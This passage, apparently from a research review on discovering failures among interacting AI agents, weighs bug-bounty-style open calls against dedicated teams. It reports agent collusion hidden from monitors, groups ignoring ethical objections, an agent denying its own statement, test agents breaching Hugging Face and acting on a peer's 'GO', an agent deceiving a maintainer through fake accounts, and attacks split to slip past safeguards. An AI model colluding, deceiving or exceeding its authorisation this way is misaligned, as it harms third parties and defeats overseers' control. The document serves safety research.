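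Because each task had a known best solution, Nakamura and colleagues could calculate how much reward each agent had missed. They compared how much the two agents with the private channel missed on average with how much the others missed. If the others missed more, the pair had an advantage. A separate language model read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair gained a larger advantage with a private channel than in games where everyone used one public channel. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude under these conditions, but the count alone is weak evidence. If the private channel made no difference, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show an increase about a third of the time. When the pair was told to maximise its joint reward, the advantage grew in 15 models, and chance would produce 15 or more only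 about 1% of the time. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, so secrecy may not explain all of the effect.

A stronger result is that agents' messages often did not match their actions. Without instructions to collude, the collusion score for messages rose by a point or more in only two models. Some pairs therefore gained an advantage without sending messages that looked suspicious. In other games, agents planned to collude but then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An organiser who accepted transcripts alone as evidence would reward some plans that were never carried out and miss some harmful collusion.

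The experiments cost about $2,000 in total, and the code is public. A small research group or a determined amateur could afford a study of this size. The harder part was designing tasks in which the cooperative result is known exactly, because the loss can't be measured without it.

### When a group overrules the member who is right

Agents may also cooperate well and still do something that each would have avoided alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to single agents and to groups built on the same model. Ten of the 12 jobs were consulting projects based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market presence and profits. The real lender, Countrywide Financial, had paid $335 million to settle claims that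 it pursued that goal through discriminatory loans.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups produced better business plans than single agents but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. Part of the gap in ethics arose because single agents refused more jobs, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the groups' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

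The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers split each job into parts, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, rarely considered the ethics of the whole. Some agents with broader roles objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them, carried on and eventually stopped writing to them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had already shown that an attacker could combine safe models to get a harmful result, and Shen and colleagues showed that a group of agents could produce one without an attacker.

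The effect varied between models. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting projects fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap in a news recommendation task did not change. GPT-4.1 showed no gap because its scores were already low when it worked alone. Five of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, but the prompts and code are public, and an outsider with ordinary access to the models could have run the same comparison.

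People can also find such failures by watching agents over a long period. In the AI Village, a public project, 27 agents from several developers work together for eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In one game, agents secretly rolled a die to decide who would be a saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs, but some agents could not find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in a correct record.

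False claims also grew as agents passed them on. When the charity Heifer International politely turned down a tool the agents had built, the agents recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that the charity used it to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. No experimenter had planned to test for this, and a short contest would probably have ended before the claim grew so large. To find it, Kozobarich needed only access to the agents' conversations and the patience to follow them, not special technical skill.

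### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known failure of this kind was discovered in stages. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but they had been exchanging messages through a shared software store.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent posted the first message on the message board on 12 May, and that an internal team saw an agent using the board later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the board again on 27 June, but they decided that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the software store and caused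 an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI investigated, repaired the store and believed it had fixed the problem. The repair wiped the message board, although the staff in charge of the repair did not understand what the board was for, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

Hugging Face recognised the attack on its systems first, using its own monitoring, in which language models sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a "swarm" of automated activity and more than 17,000 recorded events. But the company did not know whose agents were responsible, and it could not have known that they were supposed to be working separately. OpenAI's monitoring flagged other activity on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

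Some OpenAI staff had therefore seen the channel weeks before anyone connected it with the harm, which the victim had noticed only days earlier. Of the about 1,200 agents that used the board, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

Investigators needed much more access to show how the agents had influenced one another. OpenAI invited three investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 full transcripts. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits to have AI agents read this material, about 200 times what the *COLOSSEUM* experiments cost. They found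 that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Some had taken risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group, and together the agents reached goals they could not have reached alone.

OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not cover attacks on real companies. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued as if it had received permission. Testing that agent alone might have revealed only the hesitation. Other agents refused to take part.

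Outsiders might have found a milder version beforehand. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents apparently turned to each other when they got stuck. A tester could give several agents hopeless tasks in a sandbox with a shared place to write and observe them. But OpenAI was running its agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It later found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold, so someone who tested only the public product could easily have seen nothing.

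### Two more incidents that security teams uncovered

On 28 July, a few days after the OpenAI discovery, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They traced it to an agent that had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and stopped all the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions.

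Only some of this was a multi-agent failure. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found these messages and reused accounts the first agent had left behind. As in the OpenAI case, agents in separate runs shared work without permission. The attempt to deceive the open-source project attracted more attention, but it came mainly from a single agent.

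Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had spotted that attempt and warned the project's maintainer that the code was malicious, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* recounts. Two accounts argued with him, and for a time he doubted his own judgment. He did not realise that a single AI agent had created both accounts and was agreeing with itself. Demir found the harm without any special access, but he had no reason to look for cooperation between test runs. Someone might have come across the agents' public messages to each other, but only AISI could confirm that the agents belonged to separate runs.

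In the third incident, a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude for a spying campaign in 2025. Anderson explains that the group had one agent split the work into parts that looked harmless, then gave these to other agents. Each agent could accept its own part without seeing the whole. The agents were following instructions, but neither Anthropic nor the victims wanted them to cooperate. Testing each part alone would not have revealed the danger.

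Splitting up the work initially got past some of Anthropic's safeguards. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse full time, then uncovered the campaign, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The team could look across a customer's activity, whereas a victim might have noticed the break-in but could not have seen how the agents had shared the work.

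### Whether theorists had foreseen the incidents

Anderson writes of these three incidents that "none of this was unanticipated". He cites the warning by Hammond and colleagues about collusion, as well as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned of rogue swarms, agents working together to manipulate people, and attacks split into harmless-looking parts.

His claim is strongest for GTG-1002, where theorists had foreseen both the class of failure and the form it took. Jones and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a combination of safe models could do what each would refuse to do alone. The campaign turned a known laboratory result into a real attack, so it was serious but revealed little new about how agents fail.

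Theorists had foreseen the kind of failure behind the attack on Hugging Face, but much less of the detail. The warnings Anderson cites concern swarms and collusion in general, and did not specify that agents in separate tests would find each other through a software store, drop their own tasks for a common project and treat a message from a stranger as permission. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages came from training in which agents learn to delegate work to each other, a useful skill that spread to a setting where nobody wanted it.

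AISI also had not expected its agents' behaviour to go so far or be so serious. But it was mostly surprised by the deception of real people, which one agent could manage alone. The cooperation between runs was the same kind of behaviour as in OpenAI's case, and the two cases were too close together for either organisation to have learned much from the other.

A warning is better judged by whether it would have helped somebody know where to look. The warning that groups of agents might collude covers so many situations that almost any incident would seem to confirm it. Hammond and colleagues published theirs in 2025, yet OpenAI's staff let the tests continue when they came across the message board more than a year later. Anderson also chose his examples after the events. To judge the theorists' foresight, we would also need to count the warnings that have not come true.

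The GTG-1002 campaign is close to an instance of a known failure, and the other two incidents are new variants of known classes. But the theory lacked the details a tester needs to build an experiment, such as hopeless tasks and a shared place to leave notes.

### Who found what, and with what access

Published cases over-represent the organisations that publish. A shop whose pricing agents had formed a cartel, for example, would have good reason not to report it. Anthropic appears so often partly because it runs these experiments and reports them, so its frequent appearance does not show that its agents fail more often than others or that its staff are better at finding failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks of real systems by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The companies may have looked harder by then, or such hacks may have become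 easier to admit.

Even invited investigators face some pressure. METR acknowledges that it knew a report could discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, apart from cases noted in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

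The table therefore shows which ways of finding failures have worked at least once, but not how often each one works. "First shown by" means the earliest demonstration among the cases discussed here. The last column is a judgment about what someone outside the organisation could have done with ordinary access.

| Failure | First shown by | Channel of discovery | Access needed | Could an outsider have found it? |
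|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing programs keep prices high without communicating | Calvano and colleagues, 2020 | Academic simulation | A simulated market | Yes |
| Language-model firms divide a market | Lin and colleagues, 2024 | Academic simulation | Language models with a memory of earlier rounds | Yes |
| Agents hide messages in innocent-looking text | Motwani and colleagues, 2024 | Academic research | Language models and their messages | Yes |
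| Teammates with a private channel gain at the team's expense | Nakamura and colleagues, 2026 | Academic experiment | About $2,000 of model use and tasks with known solutions | Yes |
| Groups ignore members who raise ethical objections | Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Experiment by company staff and outside researchers | Ordinary use of the models | Yes |
| Agents with incompatible tasks sabotage each other | Anthropic, 2026 | Behaviour in real use, then an experiment | Three agents and a shared machine | Yes, though the hint came from real use |
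| Agents lose confidence in a correct record | Kozobarich | Long observation of a public project | The agents' conversations | Yes; an outsider did |
| Agents meant to work separately join in an attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Security alerts, an outage and the victim's monitoring | Internal messages and transcripts | The attack, yes; the forbidden cooperation, hardly |
| Agents in separate tests share messages and accounts | AISI, 2026 | Security alert, then a review of all runs | Records of the test runs | Partly; the messages were public, but not which runs they came from |
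| Agents carry out an attack split into harmless-looking parts | Jones and colleagues, 2024; in a real campaign, Anthropic, 2025 | Academic experiment; later, a company's misuse team | Several models for the experiment; customer activity for the campaign | The mechanism, yes; the campaign's use of agents, hardly |

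## Open calls and dedicated teams compared and combined

Hardly any open call has asked for failures between agents, so the fact that company teams and academics have found most of the known ones doesn't show that they search better. A fair comparison would require dedicated teams and open-call participants to search the same system. The closest example is web browsers, where employees and outsiders have searched the same code for years.

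### Employees and outsiders on the same browsers

Atefi and colleagues compared 13,137 Chromium reports from inside Google with 12,221 from outside, and 4,229 Firefox reports from inside Mozilla with 1,837 from outside. In both browsers, the two groups' reports differed significantly on all five attributes compared: release affected, severity, type of weakness, component and programming language. In Chromium, for example, employees most often reported memory buffer errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, in which a program uses memory it has already released.

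Part of the difference comes from which releases people examined. Stable releases accounted for 78.9% of outsiders' Chromium reports but only 50.1% of employees'. When Atefi and colleagues compared reports on stable releases alone, the other four attributes still differed significantly, but buffer errors were the most common weakness for both groups. With thousands of reports, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the two groups may be more alike than the tests suggest.

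The comparison also covers types of flaw, so it doesn't show how many individual flaws the employees would have missed, or which group found more for the money. It is still decent evidence for running an open call alongside a team, because outsiders who only repeated the employees' work would have reported much the same types.

*Hackers vs. Testers*, a 2018 study by Votipka and colleagues, suggests a reason for the difference. In interviews with 25 people, outside hunters and in-house testers described similar ways of working, but their different experience had taught them different things about security. A company could therefore get some of the benefit of an open call by hiring people with unusual backgrounds.

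The flaws that outsiders report may also differ from those that do damage. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All the Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and 71.4% were high severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8% of outsiders' reports. Atefi and colleagues think bounties should steer people towards the kinds of flaw that attackers use.

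Some of this gap is expected, because attackers gain little from a flaw in a version that only testers run, and they have good reason to pick the most damaging flaws they know. There were too few cases to test whether the types of weakness differed.

The equivalent check for agents would compare the failures found in contests with failures that have harmed people. Only a handful of such incidents are public, too few for statistics, but they can already help an organiser choose what to simulate. In the OpenAI and AISI incidents, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to share their work. None of the open calls described earlier offered a setting like that.

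### Crowds and automated attackers on the same AI systems

Recent comparisons on AI systems are mostly between people and automated tools. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, an open platform run by the security company Dreadnode. People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, and those who worked by hand 47.6%. But only about 5% of the efforts to solve a challenge involved automation, and the people who used it were probably more skilled and persistent to begin with. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

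OpenAI's automated attacker did much better than human red-teamers. *GPT-Red* reports that, on a copy of the arena from the contest on hidden instructions, the attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts either side made, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in effort.

The same announcement credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attack that uses fake reasoning. Participants in Gray Swan's agent challenge were already forging models' reasoning in spring 2025, and a prize-winning team in OpenAI's own contest did the same that summer. OpenAI's version may have differed in its details, but by the standard used here it was a variant, and a crowd seems to have found the method first. A company with an automated attacker may therefore soon have little need of a crowd to produce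 successful attacks on set targets, but it may still need people to come up with new methods.

Failures between agents are less suited to automated search for now. According to *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, automation helps when an exercise has clear limits, but people often disagree about what counts as a failure. At GRT 2, a public event, judges spent a whole weekend assessing every report by hand. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argues that experts from different fields must supply the first examples where none exist. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise describes manual work as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

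None of these studies compares a crowd with a hired team of people on the same AI system. In such a comparison, both groups should get the same instructions, because the wording can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to vary which harms they named and how precisely. They gave the 45 versions to one AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

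In an experiment by Feffer and colleagues, very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. For a call on agents, "find failures between these agents" would be general, "find collusion" would be in between, and "find sellers who divide a market without exchanging messages" would be specific. An organiser might use the general wording to look for new classes of failure and the specific wording to check for known ones. However, the attackers in the experiment were AI models, and the study measured how often their attacks succeeded, not how new they were. Examples might well help people succeed while drawing them towards known failures.

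### How far the evidence from software applies to agents

Bug bounties work partly because a product contains many separate flaws, outsiders can access it, one person can reproduce a flaw, and a fix removes the flaw. Groups of agents only sometimes meet these conditions.

Interacting agents can probably fail in many ways. Ten models can form 715 groups of four, if a group may include the same model more than once, and each group can meet in many markets or workplaces. But these failures are harder to separate than software flaws, so rewarding each one would encourage entrants to report a single cartel as several failures. Failures that depend on a single shared resource, such as the flooded job system, are more like ordinary software flaws.

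Outsiders can access any model that is on sale, but not the agents that a company runs internally, which have different tools and fewer safeguards. A good simulation partly makes up for this lack of access. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a close copy of the AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, and then attack the real one. GPT-Red achieved all three of its aims: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Outsiders could search for failures in the same way if companies released such copies, but otherwise they would have to guess how the real system works.

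Whether one person can reproduce a failure depends on how large the effect is. An entrant would need only about 13 runs with the enforced rules that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, and 13 without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rules' effect. The written ban cut severe collusion only from 50% of runs to 44.4%, and having the same chance of detecting that difference would take about 1,260 runs under each condition. Entrants to open calls can therefore reproduce large, frequent effects, but small or rare ones need someone with a budget for reruns.

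The least certain of these conditions is that a fix removes the failure. The simplest fix is to tell agents not to collude, but its effect varies widely. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), it brought prices close to the sellers' costs. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, and that changing the payoffs or adding a new seller worked better. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), prompts were more effective at steering GPT-5.4 away from collusion than at steering a model distilled from DeepSeek, which kept a substantial profit margin even when told to minimise prices. A report that a fix works should therefore name the models and the market, and a developer should retest the fix whenever either changes.

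The timing of a change can also matter. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion among language-model agents can persist after the incentive for it is gone and a new agent has replaced one of the partners. A change that prevents collusion may therefore fail to stop it once it has started. So a judge using the test proposed earlier for matching two reports should try each change both from the start of a run and after the failure has begun, and treat the results separately.

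A fix can also cause a different failure. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time as the lies became more frequent, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more sceptical would help here, but it could worsen the failure in the experiment where groups ignored the one member who held the decisive fact. Bounty programmes normally close a report once a fix is in place, but for agents it would be wise to rerun the tests for other known failures first.

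### What each method does better

The main advantage of an open call is the range of settings that entrants bring to it, whereas Anthropic's experiments all used Claude models. Even a large team could not test everything, since running each of the 715 groups 59 times would take about 42,000 runs in a single market. Entrants wouldn't cover all the groups either, but a freight broker or a hospital administrator might know which situations are worth trying. A team can hire a few such people, but it has to decide beforehand which kinds of experience it needs.

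Open calls also have the advantage of being independent of developers, who may be slow to look for failures that embarrass them or harm only other people. A dedicated team can be independent too, if a government institute or a charity pays for it. METR's investigators, for example, saw far more of the attack on Hugging Face than any entrant could have.

Dedicated teams do better than open calls where a search needs access, time or many controlled reruns. A salaried researcher can spend three months on an idea that comes to nothing, but few people will do that for the chance of a prize. Most of what is known about the causes of collusion among agents comes from researchers who changed one condition and reran the agents. Giving entrants logs and free use of models would reduce the teams' advantage, except where the search needs a company's internal records.

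A dedicated team is the better choice for testing a company's own system for a known failure. An open call for new variants of known failures has a good chance of adding to what a team finds, as long as entrants can build groups of agents cheaply. The evidence on new classes of failure is too thin to favour either approach, so it makes sense to have outsiders supply ideas and a team test them.

### Open ideas, then paid replication

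The simplest way to combine open calls with dedicated teams is to separate having an idea from testing it. Entrants would describe a setting, what they expect the agents to do, who would be harmed and what change should prevent the harm. They wouldn't need to run anything, so people who know a market but can't program could take part. A paid team would then build the most promising experiments and run them with and without the suggested change.

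Suppose 300 people each send one idea, and the organiser selects 20 to test. If each test used about $2,000 of model time, roughly the total cost of the *COLOSSEUM* experiments, the 20 tests would cost $40,000. If each also took a researcher two weeks, at $3,000 a week, labour would add $120,000. Prizes of $1,000 for each selected idea, plus $5,000 for each of perhaps eight that the team confirmed, would add $60,000. The total of $220,000 is far more than Palisade paid in prizes, but most of it would fund work that entrants to Palisade's bounty had to do unpaid.

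The judges could weaken the process by picking ideas that resemble failures they already know. The organiser could let them choose 15 ideas and draw the other five at random from the remaining testable ones. If the random ideas did about as well as the chosen ones over several rounds, the judges would be adding little. Entrants should also be able to check the team's set-up before the runs begin, because a badly built experiment could cause a good idea to fail.

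Once the team has confirmed a failure, an automated attacker like GPT-Red would have enough to go on to look for variants of it.

### A shared sandbox with logs

Entrants and a team can also work in the same sandbox, and Dreadnode's Crucible is an example of how such a platform can operate. Each challenge runs separately, and people can use a chat page or a program, for which Dreadnode supplies example code. The platform records and timestamps every input and output, and issues a signed token when somebody succeeds so that nobody can fake a solution.

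The logs also include people who find nothing, whom most bug bounty data leave out. Using Crucible's logs, Mulla and colleagues reported that 41.1% of users never solved a challenge and that one person made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total. In a sandbox for groups of agents, similar logs would show which markets, models and rules people had tried. An organiser could then distinguish settings that many people had searched without success from those nobody had tried, and pay the team to search the untried ones.

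Crucible's challenges have a definite solution, but a sandbox for cooperation needs another measure of failure, such as the scores for missed reward and suspicious messages that Nakamura and colleagues used. Entrants would also need a way to report harms those scores miss, or they would find only the failures the sandbox's builders had in mind.

### Planting failures to measure coverage

A shared sandbox also suits the planted failures suggested earlier. The lying scout in Anthropic's experiment shows how to plant one, because the team knew which source was unreliable and how often it lied. Others might include two agents with incompatible tasks, or a message delay that makes prices swing. The organiser should run each one beforehand to check whether and how often it occurs.

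If the organiser plants 20 failures and entrants report five, their estimated coverage is 25%. With so few planted failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Finding 20 out of 80 would narrow it to between 16% and 36%, but building 80 convincing failures would take a lot of work.

The estimate can also suggest how many real failures remain. If entrants report 12 failures that nobody planted, the sandbox would contain about 12/0.25 = 48 unplanted failures, of which 36 are still undiscovered. Using the ends of the interval gives a total from 24 to about 139, even before allowing for chance variation in the 12.

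These estimates assume that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones. Planted failures are probably easier to find, because somebody has already thought of them, so real coverage is likely to be lower than 25% and the number of failures remaining higher. The estimates also assume that finding one planted failure doesn't help people find the next, which would be untrue if the organiser had built them all from the same template.

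Varying the difficulty of the plants reveals differences that overall coverage would hide. Suppose ten of the plants occur in half of all runs and the other ten in only 2%, and that all five finds are of the common kind. Overall coverage is then 25%, but it is 50% for the common failures and zero for the rare ones. Finding zero out of ten is still consistent with a true rate as high as 31%.

Nobody can plant a new class of failure, but a team can partly make up for this by searching the sandbox before the entrants do and keeping its findings secret. If the team finds something new, the organiser can check whether entrants find it too. This is also a fairer test than a planted failure, because the failure arose on its own.

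### Two tracks in one sandbox

A controlled comparison is still missing. An open call and a dedicated team could search the same sandbox separately, with equal budgets and the same instructions. Judges would then assess the reports without knowing which group had sent them.

Suppose that entrants find five of the 20 planted failures and the team finds 11, with three in common. The comparison then depends on the eight failures that only the team found and the two that only the entrants found. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so one trial of this size would not be enough to show which method is better.

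The overlap is still useful. Together the two sides found 13 of the 20, including two that only the open call found and eight that only the team found. If the open call's two were failures among agents from different developers, for example, the organiser could keep the open call for those settings and give the rest to the team. The organiser could also use the real failures that both sides reported to make a capture-recapture estimate of how many remain.

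Giving the team and the open-call entrants the same working conditions is harder than giving them equal budgets. If only the team can see the agents' private instructions, it's impossible to tell whether a difference in results comes from its people or its access. The organiser could give a random half of the entrants the same access as the team. Comparing the two halves would show how much access helps, and comparing the half with access to the team would come closer to showing how much paid time and working together help.

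### Who might pay for it

Developers already share the cost of open calls on prompt injection. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its public arena on hidden instructions six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers as partners. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty with other leading laboratories. A contest on groups of agents could use the same arrangement, and joint sponsors could permit entrants to test the sponsors' agents together.

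The $10 million research call of June 2026 is a more direct source of money. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, describes the lack of realistic, reproducible test environments as the first major bottleneck and gives such environments particular weight. It wants them to let many agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools and memory, and to help researchers judge when results from a simulation apply outside it. Google DeepMind gives virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations as examples.

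The Cooperative AI Foundation's call *The Science of Agent Networks* lists "Red-teaming frameworks that can surface new collective failure modes at scale" among the work to fund. The plan for open ideas and paid replication could fit this description, and its $220,000 budget would fall within the call's smaller tier of grants. But the call excludes prompt injection against single agents. It also excludes simple repeated games and auctions unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents, so many of the inexpensive pricing experiments that an entrant could run at home would not qualify by themselves.

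The money would cover at most ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation expected to notify applicants in autumn 2026, but the funders do not appear to have announced any awards by early December. Since the grants last one or two years, a sandbox that depends on them may not be ready for an open call before 2027 or 2028.
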